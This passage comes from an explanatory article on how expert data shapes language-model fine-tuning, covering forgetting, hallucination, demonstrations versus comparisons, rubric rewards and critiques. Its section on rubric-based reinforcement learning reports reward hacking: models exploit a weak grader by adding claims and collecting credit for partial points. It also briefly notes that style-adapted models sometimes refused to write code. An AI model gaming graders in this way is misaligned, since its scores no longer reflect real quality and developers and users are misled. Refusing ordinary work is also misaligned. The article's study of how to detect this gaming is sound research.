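However, perplexity doesn't always predict which answers will work best as training data. When GPT-4 was told to solve the algebra problems step by step, its answers were almost as predictable as its ordinary ones, but Mistral scored 23.9% after training on them, compared with 30.2% after training on the ordinary answers. GPT-4's restatements of the human solutions were less predictable, with a perplexity of 3.5, but training on them produced a score of 31.0%.

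Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) suggest in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that repetitive, step-by-step text is easy to predict even if the model would rarely write that way itself. Before measuring perplexity, they therefore put one of the model's own answers in the prompt as an example of its style, which lowered the probability the model gave to text in other styles. They used this measure on 50 sample answers to choose how to generate the training data for each task. The chosen methods scored 64.2% on average, only slightly above the 63.0% average across all the methods.

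### Two correct proofs

Researchers call training text off-policy when the model being trained did not write it. Human demonstrations and other models' answers are both off-policy, but some off-policy text is much closer than the rest to what the model would have written. Suppose a user asks for a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even.

| Manner | Proof |
|---|---|
| Usual for the model | "Write the numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even." |
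| Unusual for the model | "Sort each number of beans into pairs. One bean is left over each time, and the two spare beans make another pair." |

Both proofs are correct. Suppose the model gives the algebraic proof 60% of the time, the bean proof 2% of the time and a wrong proof the other 38%. Training it to give only the algebraic proof makes that proof 1.7 times as likely, while training it to give only the bean proof makes that one 50 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is 0.5 for the algebraic proof and 3.9 for the bean proof. The bean proof therefore requires a much larger change to the model for the same gain in correctness.

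The larger change can damage other skills. To make the bean proof more likely, SFT makes openings such as "Write the numbers as" less likely, and the model uses the same weights for other algebra. It might then start a problem about quadratic equations by sorting things into pairs, which would not help solve it.

In a severe case reported by Ren and colleagues, Llama 2 solved 35.0% of the school mathematics problems before training but only 13.2% after training on people's explanations of everyday reasoning questions. After training on GPT-4's explanations, it solved 37.9%. The human explanations were short, which may have taught the model to skip its working. But Llama 2 still solved only 13.5% after training on versions that GPT-4 had expanded to more than four times their length. These expanded versions had slightly lower perplexity than GPT-4's own explanations, so neither brevity nor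 perplexity fully explains the drop.

Another model's answers can be just as disruptive as a person's if they are unlike what the model being trained would write. In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with a very different style. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell during the first few passes through the data, rose above its starting level, then slipped as the model overfitted. A developer who tested the model only after the first pass might discard useful data.

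In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks, such as chemistry questions, and tested them on unrelated skills. Models whose answers on the new task had moved further from the original model's, measured by KL divergence, lost more of their other skills. This relationship accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

The researchers then tested the idea on a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of a 4, so they could choose among many sets of correct labels. Training on an arbitrary set made the network forget much of what it had learned earlier about recognising clothes. Training on the correct labels closest to the network's own predictions caused the least forgetting, even less than reinforcement learning.

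SFT causes forgetting because it spreads probability over everything in the training data, and the data for a new task doesn't contain the old ones. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) illustrated this in *Retaining by Doing* with a curve that had two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT widened the hump for the new task by taking probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own answers, moved the new hump into place and left the old one largely intact.

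Some apparent forgetting is only a measurement error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers trained several models to reason in Greek and concluded that the models had lost almost nothing they seemed to forget. On one test, a software bug had added a stray marker to one model's correct answers, which made a judge fail them. Fixing the bug turned the model's apparent loss on that test into a gain.

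### Putting expert answers in the model's own words

If unfamiliar wording does the harm, a developer can try to keep the expert's knowledge and change the wording. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for about 48,000 mathematics problems in three steps:

1. The model tries each problem ten times. If any attempt reaches the right answer, one correct attempt goes into the training set.
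2. If every attempt fails, the model reads the reference solution and tries ten more times to solve the problem in its own words. Again, one correct attempt goes into the training set.
3. If these attempts also fail, the original reference solution goes in.

The training set for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 60% the model's own solutions, 24% retold solutions and 16% original solutions. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

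| Model | Before training | Original solutions | Rewritten set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7% | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.4% | 11.4% | 19.1% |

The original solutions actually made Llama worse. Rewriting turned that loss into a gain.

Changing the training rule helped even more than changing the text. Dynamic fine-tuning, a method from another group, multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, so very unlikely tokens have little effect. It brought Qwen to 36.6% with the original solutions and 42.0% with the rewritten set. But like skipping unlikely tokens, it would weaken the pharmacist's warning.

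The three steps could also save money. Qwen needed a reference solution for only 40% of the problems, so a developer could have the model try each problem first and pay experts only for the ones it gets wrong. At $300 per answer, covering 1,000 similar questions would then cost about $120,000 instead of $300,000. The developer would still need the correct final answers to identify the failures.

One retelling may not bring the text close enough to the model's usual manner. In October 2026, Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, described a method that revises each answer many times. The model starts with a draft written in its own words with the expert's solution in view. The software then repeats three steps:

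1. It picks a random point in the draft and deletes everything after it.
2. The model reads the expert's solution and continues the draft from that point in its own words.
3. The software compares the new draft with the old one and decides which to keep.

It accepts the new draft with probability

A = min(1, [p(new) / p(old)] × [k(old) / k(new)])

Here p is the probability the original model assigns to a draft without seeing the expert's solution, and k is the probability of proposing that draft when the model can see the solution. If k is the same for both drafts, the software always accepts a new draft that is more likely than the current one under the original model, and accepts one that is half as likely with probability 1/2. The ratio of k values corrects for drafts that come up often only because the model can see the solution.

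If every draft stays correct, then with enough revisions this process approaches the original model's mix of answers with the wrong ones removed. In the odd-number example, that mix would be 97% algebraic proofs and 3% bean proofs. Its KL divergence from the original model is 0.48, the smallest possible for a model that gives only correct proofs.

Karan and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5 models. The rows for other skills give average scores on tests unrelated to the new task. For chemistry and medicine, the average before training is the mean of the individual scores, because the paper's printed average of 59.7% doesn't match them.

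| Test | Before training | Ordinary SFT | One retelling | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.3% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 66.0% |
| Other skills | 60.3% | 52.0% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| Mathematics | 31.5% | 24.3% | not reported | 49.5% |
| Other skills | 42.2% | 38.9% | not reported | 42.0% |
| Medicine | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Other skills | 60.3% | 35.3% | 51.2% | 51.6% |

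The mathematics result is the most relevant to human experts, because the solutions came from the same public collection as Ren and colleagues' algebra problems, whereas GPT-5 wrote the "expert" answers for chemistry. In mathematics, ordinary SFT made the model worse. Repeated revision beat both ordinary reinforcement learning (45.7%) and a version that also used the expert solutions (47.0%).

In medicine, repeated revision was hardly better than a single retelling. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.7% to 52.3%, a larger drop than ordinary SFT caused. Medical answers are harder to check than mathematical ones, and revision may have removed some of their content, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

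An expert's solution can evidently add to what a model can do, not just strengthen its existing abilities, even when the solution is expressed in the model's own words. After training on revised chemistry answers, an Olmo model solved some problems that the original model had never solved in repeated attempts, with success rates of up to 67%.

Answers have to be revised again for every new model. Qwen did very badly when Karan and colleagues trained it on answers revised for Olmo, so a developer should keep the experts' original text. Revision also takes a lot of computing. By the paper's formula, the model must generate well over 100,000 tokens to revise an answer of the maximum length, 1,856 tokens.

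Text that is rewritten only once can also become unfamiliar to the model as training changes it. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Having the model write new answers at the start of each training pass substantially reduced forgetting.

### Facts the model doesn't know

Rewording an expert's answer can't solve every problem, because the answer may contain facts the model never learned. For example, a cardiologist might mention the result of a small trial that was not in the base model's training text. SFT makes the model more likely to state that result. The model could reduce its loss by memorising the trial, but it could also learn a broader habit of giving precise results whether or not it knows them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others suggested in 2023 that this kind of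 training teaches models to hallucinate, or make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short questions about people, places and organisations. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt. If the model never answered correctly, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

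The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its other answers had become worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

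Accuracy in % = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set consisting of known facts the model has learned to answer, and u is the same share for unknown facts. When half the facts in the training set are known and half are unknown, accuracy is 40.6% if the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. It falls to 36.4% once the model has learned all the facts.

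Training only on unknown facts also damaged the model's answers to questions it had previously always answered correctly. Its accuracy on those questions was 95.6% at the best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training on unknown facts about where places are could also damage answers about who had founded an organisation. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to give answers even when it lacked the relevant knowledge.

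They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". After 50 passes, the model trained this way answered 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it answered 34% of the questions correctly and 21% incorrectly, compared with 39% and 61% for the model trained on the facts themselves. A developer would have to decide whether removing about two-thirds of the wrong answers is worth losing some correct ones.

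### Is it a habit or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) challenge the earlier explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. When they trained a Qwen model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other previously known facts fell by about 15 points from its peak. Accuracy stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts.

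To find the cause, they taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some place names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random codes. The model had never learned either kind, so if the damage came only from a habit of answering without knowledge, both should have been equally harmful.

After the model learned a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. A million facts about places with coded names lowered it by at most 4 points. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed real pieces with code caused intermediate losses. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts mainly interfere with similar old ones. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece, because its internal representations of the two names are similar.

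This is strong evidence that interference causes most of the measured forgetting. It doesn't rule out the habit of bluffing, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model had once got right, not invented answers to questions it never knew. In a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues cite, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in their training data. If those answers were confident, the models probably learned to be confident too.

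Both explanations may therefore be partly right. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence that after a model learns a new answer, it becomes more likely to give that answer even in unrelated contexts. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models quickly lost old facts about people while slowly learning new ones, and mixing the old facts back into the training data helped only partly.

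Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies that worked better. Both need a decision about whether the model should learn the new facts at all:

- If it should, the developer can add a penalty whenever the model's probabilities move away from those of an earlier copy. This method, self-distillation, cut the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.
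- If it shouldn't, the developer can train only the attention layers, the parts that pass information between tokens. The model then learned the question-and-answer format but only about 1% of the new facts, and it kept most of its old knowledge.

The remedies also worked on 15,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Self-distillation also slightly improved the quality of the model's answers, while attention-only training lost some of the improvement from SFT.

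Scattered new facts are therefore among the less useful things to buy from an expert. Gekhman and colleagues got the best results by training on facts that the model recalled only some of the time, which gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts it always recalled. An expert can help the model use such knowledge more reliably. When an answer depends on something new, such as the trial result, it may be safer to put the source in the prompt, so that the demonstration teaches the model to answer from the source instead of from memory. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 applied these findings by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

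### How much data do people still write?

Developers have been moving away from human demonstrations since at least 2023, when Meta found that Llama 2's own answers were often as good as its annotators'. More recently, OpenThinker3 was trained on reasoning written by stronger models, and DeepSeek attributed V4.1-Flash's gains in later training mostly to machine-generated material.

These examples don't show what share of the industry's SFT data people still write. Mercor's revenue doesn't either, because it includes other kinds of work. The change also appears in research papers, where the "expert" can now be a model. It was GPT-5 in Karan and colleagues' chemistry experiment and DeepSeek-R1 in Zhang and colleagues' study. The results above give developers a reason to prefer model-written answers where they can check them, but they don't show that people have stopped writing demonstrations.

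### Copying another model's mistakes

Checking only the final answer can let bad reasoning into the training data. Ren and colleagues had Mistral answer each everyday reasoning question up to five times and kept one answer that matched the key. A model trained on these answers scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% for one trained on people's explanations. The researchers read Mistral's answers and found that many had reached the right choice through unsound reasoning. This is easy to do on a multiple-choice test, since five random guesses at a five-option question will include the right answer 67% of the time.

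Having a stronger model correct the answers is safer. In another experiment, Mistral wrote each answer and GPT-4 corrected it with as few changes as possible. Training on the corrected answers gave scores of 56.2% on school mathematics and 31.4% on algebra, about as good as training on GPT-4's own answers. But the researchers noticed that GPT-4 often left mistakes in the text.

Model-written answers can also be less varied. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, they were about three times as long as people's on average but used a narrower range of wording. Less variety makes systematic mistakes harder to remove. Ten physicians are unlikely to all give the same wrong dose, but if one model writes all ten answers and has learned the wrong dose, the training data contains no correct answer. A second model may miss the mistake too, since many models learn from much of the same text, but a pharmacist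 who read even a few of the answers would probably catch it.

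## Should experts write answers, compare them or set the grading criteria?

Experts can judge answers instead of writing them. A pharmacist might catch a wrong dose in a model's answer, for example. Experts can also choose the better of two answers, list what a good answer must contain, or comment on a draft. Each of these usually takes less time than writing an answer from scratch. The evidence mostly favours having experts write some answers first and then spend more of their time judging, but much of it comes from small models and from data that no expert produced.

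### Dividing a budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a budget between demonstrations and preference comparisons. In more than 1,000 runs, they fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The training sets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the share of demonstrations ranged from none to all. They trained each model on the demonstrations with SFT and then on the comparisons, usually with DPO.

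With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best share of comparisons rose with the number of examples. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations.

Leaving out demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. In one test question, the model had to work out the price of boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels, which together cost $99. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, it set out its steps properly but subtracted the $5 and answered $94. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, it repeated the same meaningless line. After 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it correctly answered $104. Across the mathematics tests, using even a tenth of the budget for demonstrations improved performance by 15–20% over using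 none.

The best split between demonstrations and comparisons also depends on their prices. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. They also simulated other prices, with a demonstration costing from one-fifth to ten times as much as a comparison. At most of these prices, the best plan was to buy some demonstrations and then mainly comparisons.

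As an invented example, suppose a developer has $60,000 for physicists who charge $100 an hour, which buys 600 hours. Writing and reviewing a demonstration takes one hour, and a comparison takes six minutes. Splitting the hours equally would produce 300 demonstrations and 3,000 comparisons, while collecting the same number of each would produce about 545 of both.

| Plan | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Share of time spent on demonstrations |
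|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| Three comparisons per demonstration | 461 | 1,390 | 77% |
| Nine comparisons per demonstration | 316 | 2,840 | 53% |
| Comparisons only | 0 | 6,000 | 0% |

The study's results favour the two middle plans. Even when only one example in ten is a demonstration, the physicians spend more than half their time writing. The developer could start with about 300 demonstrations, test the model, and buy comparisons once its answers are good enough to be worth comparing. Physicians should write demonstrations for cases where the model never mentions a dangerous drug interaction, because they can't teach it to mention one by choosing between its answers.

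The study is only a rough guide to spending on experts. A specialist's answer may cost hundreds of times as much as the demonstrations priced in the study, and an answer may cost well over ten times as much as a comparison. The study also used GPT-4o to produce both kinds of training data for the mathematics task and to judge the summaries and helpful answers.

### Can a model surpass the people it imitates?

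One argument for having experts judge answers instead of writing them is that a model trained to imitate people can't do better than they do. Zhang and colleagues proved this in their chess study for an idealised case in which the model samples its answers in the ordinary way. If three physicians are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, a model that reproduces their answers in equal proportions is right 70% of the time.

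The model can beat all three physicians if they make different mistakes and it always gives its most likely answer. This is how two of the chess models outplayed the weak players they were trained on. Such players often choose reasonable moves but blunder at important moments. Choosing the most likely moves raised one model's estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

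Zhang and colleagues proved that a model trained on even a single expert can surpass that expert if the expert usually answers correctly but sometimes picks an answer at random, because no particular wrong answer becomes common. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. This would explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than they did.

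In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. GPT-2, a small model, was trained on the experts' writing and answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it chose its most likely answer. When it sampled answers in the ordinary way, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

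Real people often share misconceptions, which a majority vote would preserve. Abreu and colleagues showed that a model can still outperform the people who wrote its training data if they write mainly about what they know. For example, cardiologists and dermatologists may often be wrong about each other's fields, but if each group mostly answers questions in its own field, most of the training answers will be right. A data firm loses this benefit when it asks experts to write outside their fields, such as asking a screenwriter to give financial advice.

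A model may also combine facts known to different experts. One writer might know who designed a bridge, and another where the designer was born. A model trained on both writers' answers could say where the bridge's designer was born, although nobody had written that down.

None of these three routes ensures that a model will find an idea that it can't piece together from its training data. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their own result, which came from removing errors and not from new reasoning. To go further, training has to reward good answers that nobody demonstrated. A chemist who can't design a better catalyst may still be able to test one that a model proposes. For tasks beyond any expert, paying experts to check answers may therefore make more sense, as long as they can recognise a good one.

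### Correcting unreliable demonstrations

Experts sometimes can't judge answers reliably either. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) examines what to do when both the demonstrations and the comparisons contain many mistakes. In most of its experiments, a small model supplied both kinds of data to train a larger one. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

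After SFT on the small model's answers, the larger model did better than the small one but worse than it would have done with correct answers. The researchers then compared two ways of using the small model's comparisons. The baseline was several rounds of DPO, which trained the larger model to prefer the answers that the small model chose. The alternative, iterative label refinement, used the choices to correct the demonstrations:

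1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a copy of the base model on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the prompts from the other half, so that it can't repeat mistakes it memorised from the answers to those prompts.
3. Have the judge compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lost, up to 15% of the set per round.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the corrected set, then repeat.

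Correcting the demonstrations beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model sizes. DPO improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse. DPO penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. When the penalty was weak, the model learned the judge's mistakes, and when it was strong, the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the bad demonstrations. Correcting the demonstrations avoids this problem because each round starts again from the base model.

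A judge doesn't have to be very accurate for this to help. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 pairs only the new answer is right, and in 200 only the old one is. A judge who chooses correctly 70% of the time would fix 210 demonstrations and spoil 60, a net gain of 150. But replacing demonstrations without any comparisons lowered the model's performance.

The researchers repeated the experiment under time pressure, giving workers one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 instructions and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as an unmapped forest, and another later chose a model's correct explanation to replace it. After two rounds, refinement had again improved the model more than DPO did.

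GPT-4o judged the final answers in this experiment, and it may have favoured a model trained on more machine-written text. The workers were also short of time, which is different from being unable to solve a problem even with more time. Ye and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, so their result applies only to DPO. DPO did improve the model when the comparisons were reliable, so a developer whose experts judge well has less reason to avoid it.

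### Turning a few answers into many comparisons

Iterative label refinement relies on the model sometimes writing a better answer than the person did. DITTO, introduced in *Show, Don't Tell* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024), instead adapts a model to one person's writing by treating that person's examples as better than anything the model writes.

Suppose a manager supplies four emails. DITTO first fine-tunes the model briefly on them, then has it write, say, ten emails for each of the four prompts. Pairing each of these with the manager's email for the same prompt gives 40 comparisons without further work from the manager. The model trains on these comparisons with DPO, writes new emails, and repeats the process. Most comparisons pair the manager's email with one of the model's latest attempts. Others pair it with an older attempt, and about a tenth pair a newer attempt with an older one,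 on the assumption that the model is improving.

The researchers tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 authors, using seven texts by each to train a 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged which method's output sounded more like the author. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods on average, about 12 percentage points more than SFT alone. In a second test, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails and then judged the results themselves.

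| Method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 72.1% |
| SFT on the four emails | 60.1% |
| GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt | 48.1% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 44.2% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 25.0% |

Participants evidently found it easier to show what they wanted than to describe it. To compare DITTO with ordinary preference comparisons, one of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of model answers, but DPO on these pairs did not match DITTO with four demonstrations. The original model never wrote much like that researcher, so choosing between its answers provided little information about the researcher's style. This test involved one person and only 20 final judgements, so the ratio of 500 to 4 is not a reliable estimate of how many comparisons could replace a demonstration.

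DITTO works best when the person's example is the best answer. This is nearly true by definition if the goal is to sound like that person, but a physician's example can get medical facts wrong. If it contains the wrong dose, DITTO will train the model away from its own correct answers. DITTO can also affect unrelated skills. For example, models adapted to someone's writing sometimes refused to write code.

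### Grading with an expert's criteria

A rubric lets an expert judge answers that don't exist yet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for reinforcement learning as follows:

1. An expert, or a model that has read an expert's answer, writes criteria for one prompt and says how important each one is.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
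3. Another model, the grader, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. The software combines these decisions into a score.
5. Training makes answers that score above the average for that prompt more likely, and the others less likely.

The score can be a weighted share of the criteria:

R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the accountant who answered the bakery owner used these weights and rated giving the correct profit of $32,500 as essential, deducting $1,500 for the oven as important, and warning about tax rules as optional.

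| Model's answer | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts $1,500, gives $32,500, warns about tax | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Deducts $1,500, gives $32,500, no warning | 1.7 / 2.0 | 0.85 |
| Deducts $3,000, gives $31,000, warns about tax | 0.3 / 2.0 | 0.15 |

The average is 0.67, so training would make the first two answers more likely. Both are in the model's own words, so the model isn't trained to imitate unfamiliar text. The accountant writes the rubric once, and the grader can apply it to thousands of answers.

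The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on about 3,500 medical prompts. They measured the results with HealthBench, a test in which a grader applies criteria written by physicians. In the versions with rubrics, the grader read all the criteria and gave one overall score instead of using the formula.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
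| Reinforcement learning, grader sees only the model's answer | 23.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, grader also sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The largest gain seems to come from using experts' answers as a standard for grading instead of training the model to imitate them, which raised the result from 20.4% to 31.7%. Human-written rubrics added only about three points to that. A model could write equally useful rubrics after reading a reference answer, so an expert who has already written a good answer may not need to write the rubric too.

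These figures probably favour reinforcement learning, because GPT-4o-mini graded answers both during that training and in the final test. The models trained this way had been optimised for its scores, while the one trained with SFT had not. The test also rewards answers that meet written criteria, which is what the rubrics trained the models to do. Most of the researchers worked at the data firm Scale AI.

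Rubrics may also improve style more easily than knowledge. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a model on a few hundred prompts, each with about seven criteria curated by experts. After training, 30 of 81 test answers met every criterion, up from 21. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some factual criteria.

### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

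A model trained on a rubric learns to write answers that the grader scores highly, but an expert would not always rate them as highly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), another team from Scale AI, measured the difference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three leading models then checked the grader's decisions.

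At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and counted those that all three checking models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The training score kept rising, but the HealthBench score rose at first and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger grader, the HealthBench score improved until the end. Gunjal and colleagues used the weaker grader, so some of their models' gains may be false too.

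The two graders made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for points that were only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. For example, if a criterion says "deducts $1,500 and explains that the bakery owned the oven for half the year", a grader might accept the deduction without the explanation. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes another mistake, in which graders give credit for reassurance or generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

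A better grader can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria were about what an answer should contain, so a model could gain by adding claims and lose little if some were wrong. An expert can reduce this problem by including criteria for what an answer should leave out.

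But experts can't foresee every trick. The method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training. A model compares answers from the model in training with answers from another version and turns the differences into new criteria. Developers can also have a stronger grader from a different model family recheck some answers, as researchers did every 20 training steps in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). If the two graders' scores move apart, the model in training is probably exploiting the weaker grader.

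Using several graders during training helps only if the developer combines their scores carefully. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that a simple average of several graders' scores worked no better than the best single grader. Giving more weight to confident graders, and leaving out answers on which the graders strongly disagreed, worked better than any single grader.

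### When experts disagree about the criteria

A model trained on demonstrations by ten physicians learns from all ten. But when one physician writes the rubric for a question, that person's view of a good answer determines the score of every answer the model tries. Because physicians disagree, the scores can depend on who wrote the rubric, even when the grader makes no mistakes.

Physicians agree fairly well on whether an answer is correct, but much less on how difficult a question is. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), they gave the same verdict on correctness 80% to 89% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was about 0.61 out of 1 on correctness and about 0.21 on a similar scale for difficulty. A developer who wants to pay experts only for hard questions should probably test which ones the model fails instead of asking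 one physician which are hard.

Clearer criteria help experts agree, but they are unlikely to settle cases where the right response is itself unclear. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses about 29,500 cases in which physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed more often when the criterion used evaluative language. For example, "gives suitable caution about tax" leaves more room for disagreement than "says that tax rules may differ".

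Law schools and examination boards also have difficulty grading essays consistently. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of how people grade written legal answers, detailed rubrics reduce disagreement between graders, but some graders remain stricter than others and some read the same criterion differently. High-stakes exams therefore also rely on calibrating graders, hiding answers with known scores among the real ones, and having two people grade each answer independently. Before training, a developer could similarly have two experts apply each rubric to a few of the model's answers. If the experts disagree on a criterion, the developer could rewrite it or give it less weight.

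### Commenting on a model's draft

An expert can also say what is wrong with an answer and leave the rewriting to a model. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tried this at Microsoft with business briefs about public companies. They collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals, covering 520 questions. Each person saw three model-written answers to a question, chose the best one, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. This took less than five minutes per question, while writing an answer would take an estimated two to four hours.

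A model then revised the answers in two ways. One revision used the written comments. The other used only the votes, so the model had to infer why people preferred the winning answer. For 50 questions, another 100 professionals rated the winning answer and both revisions without knowing which was which.

| Version | Average rating out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Original winning answer | 6.87 |
| Revised using written comments | 7.33 |
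| Revised using votes alone | 7.29 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original, but the difference between them was too small to be meaningful. The written comments averaged about a dozen words, and many suggestions for improvement were blank or nearly blank, so more detailed comments might have helped more. On this evidence, though, a developer could save time by collecting only votes.

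The weakest answers improved by up to four points, while answers originally rated 9 or 10 fell by an average of 2.2. Ling and colleagues suggest that unnecessary restructuring made strong answers less specific. Part of this pattern is probably statistical, because answers rated unusually high by chance will tend to look worse in any comparison. Still, it would be sensible to leave answers alone when experts are satisfied with them.

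The professionals often disagreed about which version was best. More than 70% of them chose the same version for only 7 of the 50 questions, even though the researchers had picked these questions because earlier participants had agreed about them. The professionals also mainly judged whether a brief was useful and well presented, and did not systematically check its figures. A model that adds a table during revision may also add a wrong number.

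If critiques work as well for training data, developers could get many more examples from the same amount of expert time. In the 600 hours of the earlier example, experts could write 150 to 300 briefs at two to four hours each, or give about 7,200 five-minute critiques. At seven critiques per question, that is enough to revise answers to about 1,000 questions. Ling and colleagues built their dataset to test models and did not train one on it, so a developer would need to try a small batch first and have someone check the facts in the revised answers.
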